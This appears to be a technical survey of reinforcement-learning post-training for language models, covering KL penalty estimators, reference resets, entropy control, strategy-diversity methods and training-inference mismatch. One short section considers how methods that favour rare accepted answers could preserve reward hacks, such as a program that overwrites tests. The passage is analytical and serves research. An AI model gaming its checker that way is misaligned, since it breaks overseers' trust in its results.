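Many researchers describe reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning that it settles on one peak of a distribution, and forward KL as mass-covering. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) names reverse KL as the main reason trained models stay close to what the base model already does. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the mode-seeking intuition comes from fitting simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, to a distribution with two peaks, and that a flexible model can match both peaks under either divergence.

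*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that entropy can collapse when the policy is too simple. It reports training bigram models, which choose each token based only on the previous one, from eight random base models. In all eight cases, nearly every output became valid while entropy fell toward zero, although a bigram model could have come much closer to the target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues' argument probably fits a large language model better because it is far more flexible, but it uses the same weights for every prompt and can't match the optimum exactly on all of them.

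*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared its own penalty, CoKL, with forward and reverse KL, JS and an entropy term, at several strengths and with five seeds each. The standard penalties either lowered accuracy or let the mix of correct answers drift further from the reference model's. With CoKL, the model could still produce more of the correct answers within 64 samples, at similar accuracy. The paper averages over the seeds, so its results don't show whether any penalty made the runs more alike.

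### How the software estimates the penalty

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so the software estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. Let x again be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. The three common estimators are

$$k_1=-\ln x,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln x)^2,\qquad k_3=x-1-\ln x$$

In the earlier example, the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reference model gives each 0.5, and the true divergence is 0.37.

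| Estimator | Common token | Rare token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

By this test k1 and k3 are correct and k2 is not. Training, however, uses the gradient of the penalty, and a correct estimate can have a wrong gradient. The policy's weights affect both the value of the estimate k and which tokens the policy samples, so the full gradient has two parts:

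$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\ln\pi]$$

The software computes only the first part if the developer adds k to the loss, and only the second if the developer subtracts k from the reward. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a Few Pitfalls in KL Divergence Gradient Estimation for RL*, warn that differentiating an estimate in the loss usually gives the wrong gradient. *SeRL* (2025) notes that GRPO puts k3 in the loss, while RLOO and REINFORCE++ put k1 in the reward.

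*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. The table lists the results beside the average gradient for the common token's logit in the example. A positive gradient means the penalty moves the policy back toward the reference model.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training result |
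|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | +0.20 (correct) | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at some values of β |
| k2 in the loss | +0.20 (correct) | Not tested |
| k3 in the loss | +0.40 | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.20 | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

In the loss, k1 does not restrain the policy on average and only adds noise. In the reward, k3 pushes the policy in the wrong direction in this example, because it penalizes the rare token by 2.39 and the common one by only 0.14. The policy therefore learns to avoid the rare token even more. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to bias and high variance. The example shows how the bias can move a concentrated policy further from the reference model.

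GRPO puts k3 in the loss, which gives the gradient of the forward KL divergence at each token. A GRPO run with a KL penalty therefore does not optimize the reverse-KL objective in its formula. Shah and colleagues found that putting k1 in the reward performed better. With Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, this gave average relative improvements of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science tests outside the training subject.

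*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) confirms that k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence's value. When k2 is used in the loss, its gradient is still correct for a single token, because differentiating ½(ln x)² gives −ln x times the gradient of ln π, which is the same gradient that k1 gives in the reward. For a whole response the two gradients differ, because k1 in the reward also accounts for how a token affects the divergence later in the response.

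### When a rare token causes a spike

With k3 in the loss, a sampled token's update includes a push of size β(x − 1) toward the reference model. This push becomes very large when the policy samples a token that training has made much less likely than it is under the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 10% and the policy gives it 0.01%, so that x = 1,000. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the push from k3 is about 40. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight is 2.65, so the penalty far outweighs the reward for that token. With k2, the push would be only 0.04 × ln 1000 ≈ 0.28. At β = 0.0001, the push from k3 would be about 0.1.

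The policy samples such a token about once in 10,000 draws at that position, so its average effect is modest. A batch that contains one can still produce an unusually large gradient, although averaging over thousands of other tokens reduces the effect.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports this difference in diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. Gradients spiked with k3 and stayed smooth with k2. With k1 in the loss, the estimated divergence fell far below zero and the gradients grew out of control. These runs used whole-response probabilities, which can make x far more extreme than single-token probabilities do.

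### Whether to drop the penalty

Yu and colleagues' DAPO recipe omits the KL penalty. The usual argument for omitting it is that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. The penalty can then be large because the divergence adds up over a response. If a 4,000-token response has an average divergence of 0.01 per token, the total is 40. The penalty is 1.6 at β = 0.04, which is more than the reward for a correct answer, but only 0.004 at β = 0.0001.

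A second argument concerns exploration. *SAGE* (2026) says that reverse KL stabilizes training but confines the search to what the reference model already favors. The penalty discourages other responses without ruling them out, since softmax gives every token some probability. A response with a reference probability of e⁻²⁰ would incur a penalty of at most 20β, or 0.2 at β = 0.01. Removing the KL term removes this penalty, but it doesn't favor the rarer of two equally rewarded strategies.

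The main reason to keep the KL penalty is to prevent training from failing. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on number puzzles with rollouts from weights several updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with β = 0.005 when they used the k1 estimator in the reward or the k3 estimator in the loss. In their runs with fresh rollouts, smaller values of β gave higher accuracy. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found a similar trade-off in long GRPO runs, where raising β to 0.04 delayed collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. If a run with a penalty keeps improving and one without it fails, the penalty may explain the difference, but the run with the penalty may also have learned more slowly.

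### ProRL and planned resets

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) keeps a very small KL penalty and periodically replaces the reference model. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) applied it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that could already reason at length. They argue that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to base models, which start without this ability.

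They trained on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with β = 0.0001 and clipping bounds of 0.2 and 0.4. They skipped prompts whose rollouts were all right or all wrong. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight consecutive runs. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they sometimes performed a hard reset, replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clearing the optimizer's running averages.

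The first run ended with unstable training and falling validation scores. When the researchers simply extended it, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a hard reset with the same settings, scores improved again. In other runs, progress stalled as the estimated KL divergence suddenly rose. With β = 0.0001, the penalty can be as large as the reward only when that estimate is very large, so these spikes fit the researchers' explanation that the penalty had begun to dominate the loss.

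According to the report's summary, the final model gained 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The results section gives 15.7 for mathematics. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format, which the original model had not followed.

The effect of the resets is hard to isolate because each one changed the reference model and the optimizer together, and several coincided with new data, rewards or numbers of rollouts. Liu and colleagues report no repeated seeds, and they chose when to intervene by watching the run, so a second run could have had its resets at different steps. In a separate comparison, a KL penalty with coefficient β = 0.0001 slowed the fall in entropy relative to no penalty. The optimum of the penalized objective can't explain this, because at that β a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward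 response by e¹⁰⁰⁰. Any real effect must therefore come from the path of training.

### What a reset does to the optimum

Each reset starts the next stage from the previous stage's policy. If every stage reaches its optimum, the exponential factors multiply, and after t stages the policy is

$$\pi_t(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)\,e^{\,t\,r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for a fixed reference model with β/t in place of β. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 2.7 in the first stage and by about 22,000 over ten stages, which is also the factor for β = 0.01 with no resets. Equally rewarded strategies still keep their original ratio.

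Resets could nevertheless work better than a weaker penalty, because each stage requires only a small change. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Audrey Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem on which the starting model finds the best response within six attempts on average. Ordinary policy gradient first makes that response extremely rare, even as the average reward rises, and then needs an enormous number of steps to recover it. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise isn't the cause. A fixed KL penalty doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to permit a nearly optimal policy takes effect only after the best response has almost vanished.

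If the reference model is reset at each stage and each stage is solved exactly, the reward after t stages is at most β ln C / t below its maximum, where β is the penalty strength and C is the average number of attempts the starting model needs to produce a best response. For C = 6 and a strong penalty of β = 1, that limit is 0.18 after ten stages and 0.018 after 100. Audrey Huang and colleagues prove that if each stage comes close enough to its optimum, the policy still produces best responses at least half as often as the starting model on most prompts. The guarantee covers the total probability of best responses, so one strategy among them can still disappear.

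*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference model with shrinking the KL penalty's coefficient to β/i in stage i. The two methods have the same optimum if every stage converges. The shrinking penalty did better than a fixed one but not as well as resets. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the good region it has just found, while a weaker penalty toward the original model does not.

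Resetting the reference model to the latest policy preserves any accidental drift. Suppose the starting model uses two correct strategies equally often, and by the first reset one run has moved to 70:30 and another to 30:70. Before the reset, the penalty pulled both runs back toward 50:50. Afterward, it holds the first run at 70:30 and the second at 30:70. A fixed reference model can therefore reduce differences between runs, while a reset can make them last. An unplanned restart has the same effect only if the software loads the resumed checkpoint as the new reference model.

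## Whether keeping entropy high leads a run to different behavior

A KL penalty ties the policy to a particular model, whereas an entropy bonus rewards randomness of any kind. The developer adds the policy's entropy to the objective, multiplied by a coefficient τ:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]+\tau H(\pi)$$

This amounts to a KL penalty whose reference model gives every possible response the same probability, so the best policy is

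$$\pi(y)\ \propto\ e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

All correct responses are equally likely under this policy. Because the bonus is computed over responses rather than strategies, a strategy that the model can word in a thousand ways gets a hundred times the probability of one that it can word in ten.

Wrong responses also keep some probability. With rewards of 1 and 0 and τ = 0.1, each wrong response is about 22,000 times less likely than each correct one. If there are a million wrong responses for every correct one, the best policy is right only about 2% of the time. Halving τ raises that to 99.8%, so a small change in the coefficient can determine whether the best policy is almost always right or almost always wrong. Wrong responses lose all their probability only in the limit as τ approaches zero, so Lochab and colleagues are incorrect when they state that the best policy never gives a wrong response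 below some value of τ.

### How the bonus rewards wrong answers in training

In practice, the software computes the bonus from the next-token distribution at each position, whether or not variety is useful there. Suppose the policy is choosing a digit in a calculation and assigns 97% probability to the right digit and 1% to each of three wrong ones. The bonus lowers the right digit's logit and raises the other three. Even a small increase in the chance of error at each token adds up over a long solution. If a solution depends on 100 such tokens and the chance of an error at each rises from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of getting them all right falls from 90% to 37%.

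Normally the reward counteracts the entropy bonus. But when every rollout in a group is correct, all advantages are zero, and Lochab and colleagues point out that the bonus alone then determines the update. It spreads probability over all outputs, including wrong ones, on exactly the prompts that the model has mastered. In their artificial environment with three correct outputs out of 20, a larger bonus coefficient left more probability on the wrong outputs.

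They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four entropy-bonus coefficients between 0.0005 and 0.005. Average pass@64 on mathematics tests ranged from 80.3% to 82.0%, compared with 81.9% without the bonus.

A fixed coefficient also can't adjust as entropy changes during training. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, warn that the bonus can push entropy too high late in a run and outweigh the advantages. An adaptive controller avoids this by comparing measured entropy with a target during training and adjusting the strength of the bonus.

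### One controller, step by step

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, developed a controller called REPO-R. It changes each token's advantage A according to the token's probability p:

$$A' = A-\zeta\,|A|\,\ln p$$

Since ln p is negative, a positive ζ increases every advantage, and it does so most for rare tokens. With ζ = 0.05 and two correct rollouts out of eight, the advantages become:

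| Token's probability | In a correct rollout (A = +1.73) | In a wrong rollout (A = −0.58) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +1.74 | −0.57 |
| 1% | +2.13 | −0.44 |

Rare tokens gain more probability when they appear in correct rollouts and lose less when they appear in wrong ones. Both changes raise entropy.

The controller sets ζ as follows:

1. It measures the policy's entropy in the first iteration, takes that value as the target, and starts with ζ = 0.001.
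2. After each iteration, it doubles ζ if entropy is below the target and halves it if entropy is above.
3. If entropy is still too high when ζ drops below 0.0001, ζ becomes −0.0001. From then on, the controller doubles its size in the negative direction, which lowers entropy.
4. The size of ζ never exceeds 0.05. Starting from 0.001, it reaches that limit after six iterations of low entropy.

A final rule keeps the adjustment from changing an advantage's sign, so REPO-R never rewards a token in a wrong rollout. The adjustment is also proportional to |A|, so it is zero when every rollout in a group is correct. In that case an ordinary entropy bonus would still change the policy, with no reward gradient to counter it.

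ADAPO, also by Petrenko and colleagues, controls entropy by adjusting a different part of the update, the upper clipping bound. It raises the bound by 5% when entropy is too low and lowers it by 5% when entropy is too high, keeping it between 0.20 and 0.32.

Xu and colleagues' method, OPEFO, estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then scales the two kinds of update so that they balance. It has no target entropy level. If the updates that lower entropy add up to 3 and those that raise it add up to 1, OPEFO multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 1.5. The balance is only as accurate as the estimate, which comes from Hao and colleagues' formula. Xu and colleagues regard the formula as a close approximation, although it assumes that each context has separate logits.

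Entrocraft, a method by Li and colleagues, adjusts entropy by discarding rollouts. When entropy is below a chosen range, it trains only on rollouts with negative advantages, and when entropy is above the range, only on those with positive advantages. The researchers used it to test different entropy targets. With a constant target of 0.5, entropy began to fluctuate sharply after about 200,000 training samples, and accuracy dropped. They suggest that by then the policy made so few mistakes that the steps meant to raise entropy had very few rollouts to train on.

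An entropy target that fell steadily from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 worked best. After 400,000 samples, the run with this target averaged 16.2% on AIME 2025, compared with 9.4% for GRPO. This suggests that variety matters more early in a run than at the end.

### Cumulative entropy and test accuracy

Petrenko and colleagues compared these methods on AppWorld and on competition mathematics, with three seeds for each. In AppWorld, a model carries out everyday tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. They trained on 90 of these tasks and tested on 168 ordinary ones (Test Normal) and 417 harder ones (Test Challenge). For mathematics, they trained on 563 problems and tested on AIME 2024 and 2025, with responses limited to 4,096 tokens.

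The table shows the AppWorld results for Qwen3-8B, as means and standard deviations over the three seeds. The last column compares entropy at the best checkpoint with entropy at the start.

| Method | Test Normal | Test Challenge | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46% ± 1 | 21% ± 2 | −64% |
| GRPO with adaptive entropy bonus | 48% ± 3 | 26% ± 2 | −6% |
| GRPO with REPO-R | 49% ± 1 | 25% ± 2 | −9% |
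| DAPO | 51% ± 3 | 28% ± 1 | +40% |
| ADAPO | 53% ± 2 | 30% ± 2 | −2% |
| GSPO | 56% ± 4 | 32% ± 3 | +2% |
| RLOO | 53% ± 5 | 32% ± 5 | +4% |

Petrenko and colleagues also added up each run's entropy over all the steps before a checkpoint and plotted this total against the checkpoint's test accuracy. The two rose together, more clearly on AppWorld than on AIME. They conclude that entropy over the whole course of training matters more than its final value.

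Some of this correlation would appear even if entropy had no effect. Cumulative entropy can only grow as training continues, and accuracy usually rises too. A run with a constant entropy of 0.1 has a total of 10 after 100 steps and 20 after 200. The algorithms also differ in their clipping, their scaling of advantages and their number of updates per batch, any of which could affect accuracy directly.

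A fairer test changes only the entropy control. Adding either the adaptive bonus or REPO-R to GRPO prevented most of the fall in entropy and raised the Test Challenge score by 4 or 5 points. These gains are about 2.5 to 3 times their standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three runs per method. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the bonus raised GRPO's Test Challenge score from 46% to 49%, and REPO-R raised it to 54%. Preventing a large loss of entropy therefore probably improves scores on AppWorld.

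Runs with more entropy did not always score higher. When Qwen3-32B was trained on AppWorld, DAPO's entropy roughly quadrupled and ADAPO's doubled, yet ADAPO scored 6 points higher on Test Challenge. RLOO, which makes one update per batch, lost 36% of its entropy and had the best Test Challenge score, 61%.

On AIME, Qwen3-8B's scores were nearly the same with every method. With Qwen3-32B, the ranking by entropy was the exact reverse of the ranking by score:

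| Method | Change in entropy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +28% | 53% | 39% |
| GRPO | +40% | 51% | 36% |
| REPO-R | +117% | 49% | 35% |
| ADAPO | +198% | 46% | 34% |
| DAPO | +519% | 43% | 31% |

Entropy did not collapse under GRPO in these runs, so the controllers had no collapse to prevent. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's developers had already tuned it heavily for AIME-style problems, whereas AppWorld requires a model to discover new abilities.

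Entropy control did not visibly make scores more similar across seeds either. With Qwen3-32B, the standard deviation of Test Challenge scores was 3 points for GRPO and 6 for REPO-R.

Petrenko and colleagues took Qwen3-8B checkpoints trained on AIME problems with GRPO or REPO-R and trained them further on AppWorld. Both algorithms had reached 45% on AIME 2024, but the GRPO checkpoints learned the new task much less well. The same happened when AppWorld came first. This is a difference in behavior, since policies with equal scores differed in how well they learned a new task. If each run kept its own algorithm in the second stage, part of the gap may come from that stage, because GRPO also did worse on AppWorld when training started with that task.

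### Varied wording and varied strategies

A policy can have high token entropy but use only one method. Suppose two policies write solutions of 500 tokens. The first chooses between two equally likely methods at the first token, and the rest of the text is fixed by that choice. Its average entropy per token is ln 2 / 500 ≈ 0.0014 nats. The second always uses the same method but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at 100 positions, so its average entropy is about 0.14 nats, 100 times that of the first.

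Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, address a related problem, which is that ordinary entropy also counts variety among wrong answers. Their measure, effective entropy, includes only the responses that the checker accepts:

$$H_{\text{eff}}=-\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y)\ln\pi(y)$$

Their training method, VEPO, adds this quantity to the GRPO objective. The added term applies only to correct responses and reinforces less likely ones more strongly.

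Effective entropy can rise without a policy learning any new strategy, because it also depends on accuracy. If Z is the probability of a correct answer and H_c is the entropy among correct answers, effective entropy equals Z·H_c − Z ln Z. Suppose a policy has one strategy with 1,000 equally likely wordings, so H_c is 6.9. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 90% and nothing else changes, effective entropy rises from 3.8 to 6.3. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure mixes accuracy with variety, and they measured strategies separately.

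For that comparison, they used 441 MATH500 problems on which GRPO and VEPO had each given at least eight correct answers in 32 attempts. They drew eight correct answers per problem from each method so that higher accuracy could not inflate the count. After removing the final answers, they grouped the solutions with software that compares their meaning. They had already set and checked the grouping rule using 600 pairs of solutions that two mathematicians had labeled as the same or different strategies.

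GRPO's eight answers contained 2.31 strategies on average and VEPO's contained 2.68, a difference of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50). The most common strategy accounted for 68% of GRPO's answers and 61% of VEPO's. The policy trained with VEPO therefore used a somewhat wider range of correct methods, at least on problems that both policies could solve fairly often. VEPO also raised average accuracy on six tests by about 2 points with each of three seeds, at both model sizes.

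An ordinary entropy bonus also kept token entropy above GRPO's in these experiments, but it raised average accuracy by only 0.3 points and slightly lowered pass@32. Lochab and colleagues measured the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that were absent from the other correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 18.2% for GRPO and 15.4% with an entropy bonus, so the bonus did not make correct solutions more varied by this measure either.

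### A warning index based on gradients

The index that Huang and colleagues use to track concentration doesn't depend on entropy. They call it the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI). For G rollouts of the same prompt, let v be the gradient of a rollout's log-probability with respect to the logits. Then

$$\text{MEI}=\frac{\big\|\sum_i v_i\big\|^2}{\sum_i\|v_i\|^2}$$

If the gradients all have the same length and their average cosine similarity is c, the index is 1 + (G − 1)c.

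The warning threshold of 1.013 is three standard deviations above normal for two models that had not yet gone through RLVR, measured on three datasets. In the experiments, G was 16, so the threshold corresponds to an average similarity of only 0.0009. Crossing it means the rollouts have become slightly more alike than they were before training. It doesn't show how many strategies remain or when accuracy will fall. A developer could still treat a crossing as a reason to inspect the responses, and checking for one takes little extra computation because the software can compute the metric from the logits during training.

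### Methods that balance correct answers

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), by Lochab and colleagues, aims for a policy that gives only correct answers and makes them all equally likely. Its objective is

$$\ln Z-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u\,\|\,q)$$

where q is the policy's distribution over correct answers and u is the uniform one. In practice, UCPO keeps the total advantage of a group's correct rollouts the same but divides it differently. A fraction 1 − τ goes to the correct rollouts in equal parts, and the rest goes to them in inverse proportion to their probabilities.

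Suppose three of eight rollouts are correct. Two give an answer that the policy produces 30% of the time, and the third gives one it produces 1% of the time. GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of 1.29. With τ = 0.2, the value used in the experiments, UCPO gives the rollout with the rare answer 1.76 and the other two 1.06 each. This reweighting weakens the feedback cycle that favors common strategies, but only when the rare answer appears in the group. If all eight rollouts are correct, the total advantage is zero and UCPO changes nothing, so it avoids that flaw of the entropy bonus.

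In the artificial environment, UCPO changed the final behavior. GRPO concentrated on one of the three correct outputs, whereas UCPO kept all three at similar probabilities and gave almost no wrong answers. If every run keeps an even mix, the runs can't differ in which correct output they end up favoring.

The results for language models cover scores and variety. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, UCPO raised pass@64 on AIME 2024 from 70% to 80%, or three more problems out of 30. Lochab and colleagues describe 10 points as the largest gain, but their results for Qwen2.5-7B include a larger one, from 43.3% to 56.7%. A competing method that adds an entropy-based bonus to the advantages matched UCPO on the DeepSeek model and did better on Qwen2.5-7B, with 60%. UCPO had the highest average pass@64 across five tests for all three models, 0.2 to 0.8 points above the next best method. Its correct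 solutions also had the highest share of distinct expressions among the seven methods, at 21.5%.

UCPO's formula weights individual responses, although the theory behind it treats each answer as a whole strategy. If the software uses the probability of the full response, an unusually long or oddly worded solution also counts as rare. Some of the extra weight may therefore go to new wordings of a familiar method.

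Huang and colleagues' Mesh Learning instead works with four named approaches to each training problem, written by another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The policy produces separate rollouts for each approach. Mesh Learning measures how much the log-probability of each approach's correct solutions has grown, converts the four increases into shares with the softmax function, and penalizes the shares for differing from 25%. If the increases are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are about 71%, 10%, 10% and 10%, so the penalty holds back the first approach and promotes the others. If all four increases are 3, there is no penalty.

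The penalty depends on how much each approach has grown since the start, so it tends to preserve the approaches' original proportions, whereas UCPO is designed to make correct answers equally common. At test time, the model receives no suggestions and proposes its own approach.

Mesh Learning's largest gain over the best competing recipe was 13.4 points, on AIME 2026 with Qwen3-4B. With that model, its gains on the other mathematics and science tests ranged from 2.1 to 5.0 points. More important for comparing runs, accuracy on AIME 2026 eventually collapsed under all five standard recipes but stayed stable under Mesh Learning. Huang and colleagues found that the collapsing models had become harder to prompt into using different methods. This is a difference in what the policy can do, and it fits their explanation that the loss of strategies causes the collapse.

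### When the rare strategy is an exploit

VEPO, UCPO and Mesh Learning all rely on the checker to identify correct responses. If the checker accepts an exploit, they will protect it as they would an unusual proof. In the UCPO example, the rare answer's advantage rises from 1.29 to 1.76 whether the answer is a second valid method or a program that overwrites the tests.

Ordinary GRPO tends to suppress an exploit that starts out much rarer than the honest solution. A method that favors rare accepted answers weakens this accidental protection, but it could also keep the honest solution from disappearing on a problem where the exploit is already more common. Both effects are predictions from the update rules, because the experiments with these methods measured mathematics, science and programming scores, not reward hacking.

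## Why training becomes unstable: numerical mismatch, spikes and collapse

A run can also fail while its policy still produces varied outputs. Much of the research on sudden training collapse concerns training-inference mismatch, in which two programs that should compute the same probabilities produce slightly different ones.

### From a rounding error to a wrong update

Most systems generate rollouts with sampling software such as vLLM, which produces one token at a time, and compute weight updates with training software such as FSDP, which processes a whole response in parallel. The two programs add numbers in different orders and round differently, so they can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights.

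*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) examines a sentence Qwen3-8B wrote about a competition problem. After "The problem states", the sampling software's most likely next word was "that", whereas the training software gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break. At most other positions, the two programs' probabilities were nearly the same. In a GRPO run with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the average difference was small, but the largest in a batch could reach 1.0 in log-probability, a factor of 2.7 in probability.

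Suppose the training software gives a sampled token 2.7 times the probability that the sampling software gave it. The importance ratio depends on the token's probability at the time of sampling, which developers can get in two ways. With recomputation, the training software calculates this probability again, so the ratio is exactly 1 before the first update, which hides the mismatch. With bypass, developers use the sampling software's probability, so the ratio is already 2.7 before the first update. If the upper clipping bound is 1.2, the token then contributes no gradient when the rollout is correct and 2.7 times the usual gradient when it is wrong.

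Mismatch also pushes a token's logit up or down regardless of which token is better. Suppose the training software gives a token a probability of 50% and the sampling software gives it 52%. The gradient for the token's logit is +0.5 times the advantage when the policy samples that token and −0.5 times the advantage when it samples something else. If the advantage is the same either way, the two should cancel on average, but at the sampler's frequencies, 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 leaves +0.02 times the advantage. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) calls this push the drift. GRPO's advantages average zero over a group, but the average is positive for partial answers on the way to a correct result and negative for those that already contain an error, so the drift doesn't cancel in either case.

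The later steps toward a collapse are less certain. Wrong or extreme weights make the gradient noisier. Noisy updates may then move the policy toward outputs on which the two programs disagree more, which makes the next batch worse, and eventually reward falls. Researchers have measured the initial disagreement and its growth around a collapse, but this explanation for the growth is still a hypothesis.

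### Unlikely tokens and long responses

The same numerical disagreement does more harm to unlikely tokens. Let p be the training software's probability for a sampled token and q the sampling software's. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measure the disagreement as a difference in log-odds:

$$\varepsilon=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q},\qquad \frac{p}{q}=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

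With ε = 0.5, the weight p/q is 1.006 for a token with 99% probability and 1.58 for a token with 10% probability. In measurements on a mixture-of-experts model, the spread of ε differed by less than a factor of two between the most and least confident tokens. Mismatch therefore distorts the weights most where the policy is uncertain, which is also where a run is likely to try a rare strategy.

Errors compound over a response because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the training software computed a probability 0.1% higher than the inference software did for each of 1,000 tokens, its probability for the whole response would be 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as high. Random errors partly cancel. If they are independent across tokens and typically 1% per token, the error in the response's log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √1000 ≈ 0.32, so the ratio between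 the two probabilities for the response typically lies between about 0.7 and 1.4.

Weighting each response by its ratio corrects the mismatch in principle, but a few heavily weighted responses can dominate the average. The effective sample size measures how much of the batch effectively contributes to the average. If the total error is normally distributed with variance s², the effective sample size is a fraction e^(−s²) of the batch.

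| Typical error per token | Effective share, 1,000 tokens | Effective share, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 67% |
| 2% | 67% | 20% |
| 5% | 8% | 0.005% |

A large total error doesn't have to ruin training, though. Li, Zhou and Lan trained Qwen3-0.6B on number puzzles with a sampler that stored the weights in 8 bits. On long responses, the errors added up to 8.9 in log-probability, or a factor of about 7,300 in probability. Without a correction, the model reached 26.4% accuracy. When they subtracted the drift from each update, it reached 46.5%, the same as with an ordinary 16-bit sampler.

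### The zero-mismatch experiment

Zhong and colleagues built a sampling program, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training software's to the last bit. It runs the same model code and GPU routines as the training software, and those routines add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size. Apart from chance, a run with VeXact therefore differs from a run with vLLM only in lacking the mismatch.

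The experiments first used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, with one update per batch and without clipping, which could mask the effect. They then used GRPO with four updates per batch. The table shows training rewards.

| Setup | With vLLM | With VeXact |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 | Reached 0.753 |
| GRPO with recomputation, Qwen3-1.7B | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero around step 1,665 | Stayed near 0.93 |
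| GRPO with bypass, Qwen3-1.7B | Fell to about 0.4 | Stayed near 0.93 |

In the REINFORCE comparison, the score on AIME 2024 fell from 29.3% to 6.7% with vLLM and reached 53.4% with VeXact. Training was also more stable with VeXact when using REINFORCE on Qwen3-1.7B, and when using GRPO on a second set of problems and on a Llama model. Runs with two more seeds led to the same conclusion.

This is strong evidence that mismatch alone can destabilize a run, at least in mathematics, the only subject tested. But mismatch often does less damage. Yu, Zhao and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models without any correction for it, and all three still finished slightly above their starting scores on average.

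The two GRPO failures seem to have different mechanisms. Recomputation skewed the size of the updates, more so for tokens in wrong rollouts. With bypass, 17.3% of tokens in the first ten steps of a test run changed probability in the opposite direction to their advantage. Zhong and colleagues report no such reversals with VeXact. This is surprising because updates on other tokens can also change a token's probability through the shared weights.

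They then tested corrections on the vLLM runs. The combination that followed VeXact most closely capped the weights of individual tokens and discarded whole responses with too much total mismatch. Discarding worked better when the filter compared the two programs at the same model weights than when it compared the updated policy with the sampler. These corrections throw away some useful data, and without a reference like VeXact, developers have to find the thresholds by trial and error. VeXact's fixed order of addition also rules out some of the optimizations that make sampling fast.

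### Mismatch as a failure of optimization

Changing the learning rate can also prevent a collapse. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch rose. The gradient norm (the size of the gradient) had also been growing, although the useful part of the gradient should shrink as a model fits its training data. They concluded that noise was coming to dominate the gradient.

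At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the mismatch stayed low. If the mismatch came only from a fixed level of rounding error, the learning rate would not affect it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training can move the weights into regions where small numerical differences have larger effects on the output.

They use response length as a warning sign. Around step 100, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps. They prove that, under mild assumptions, mismatch changes the gradient by at most a constant times the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold. The surge came about 200 steps before the collapse, leaving time to intervene.

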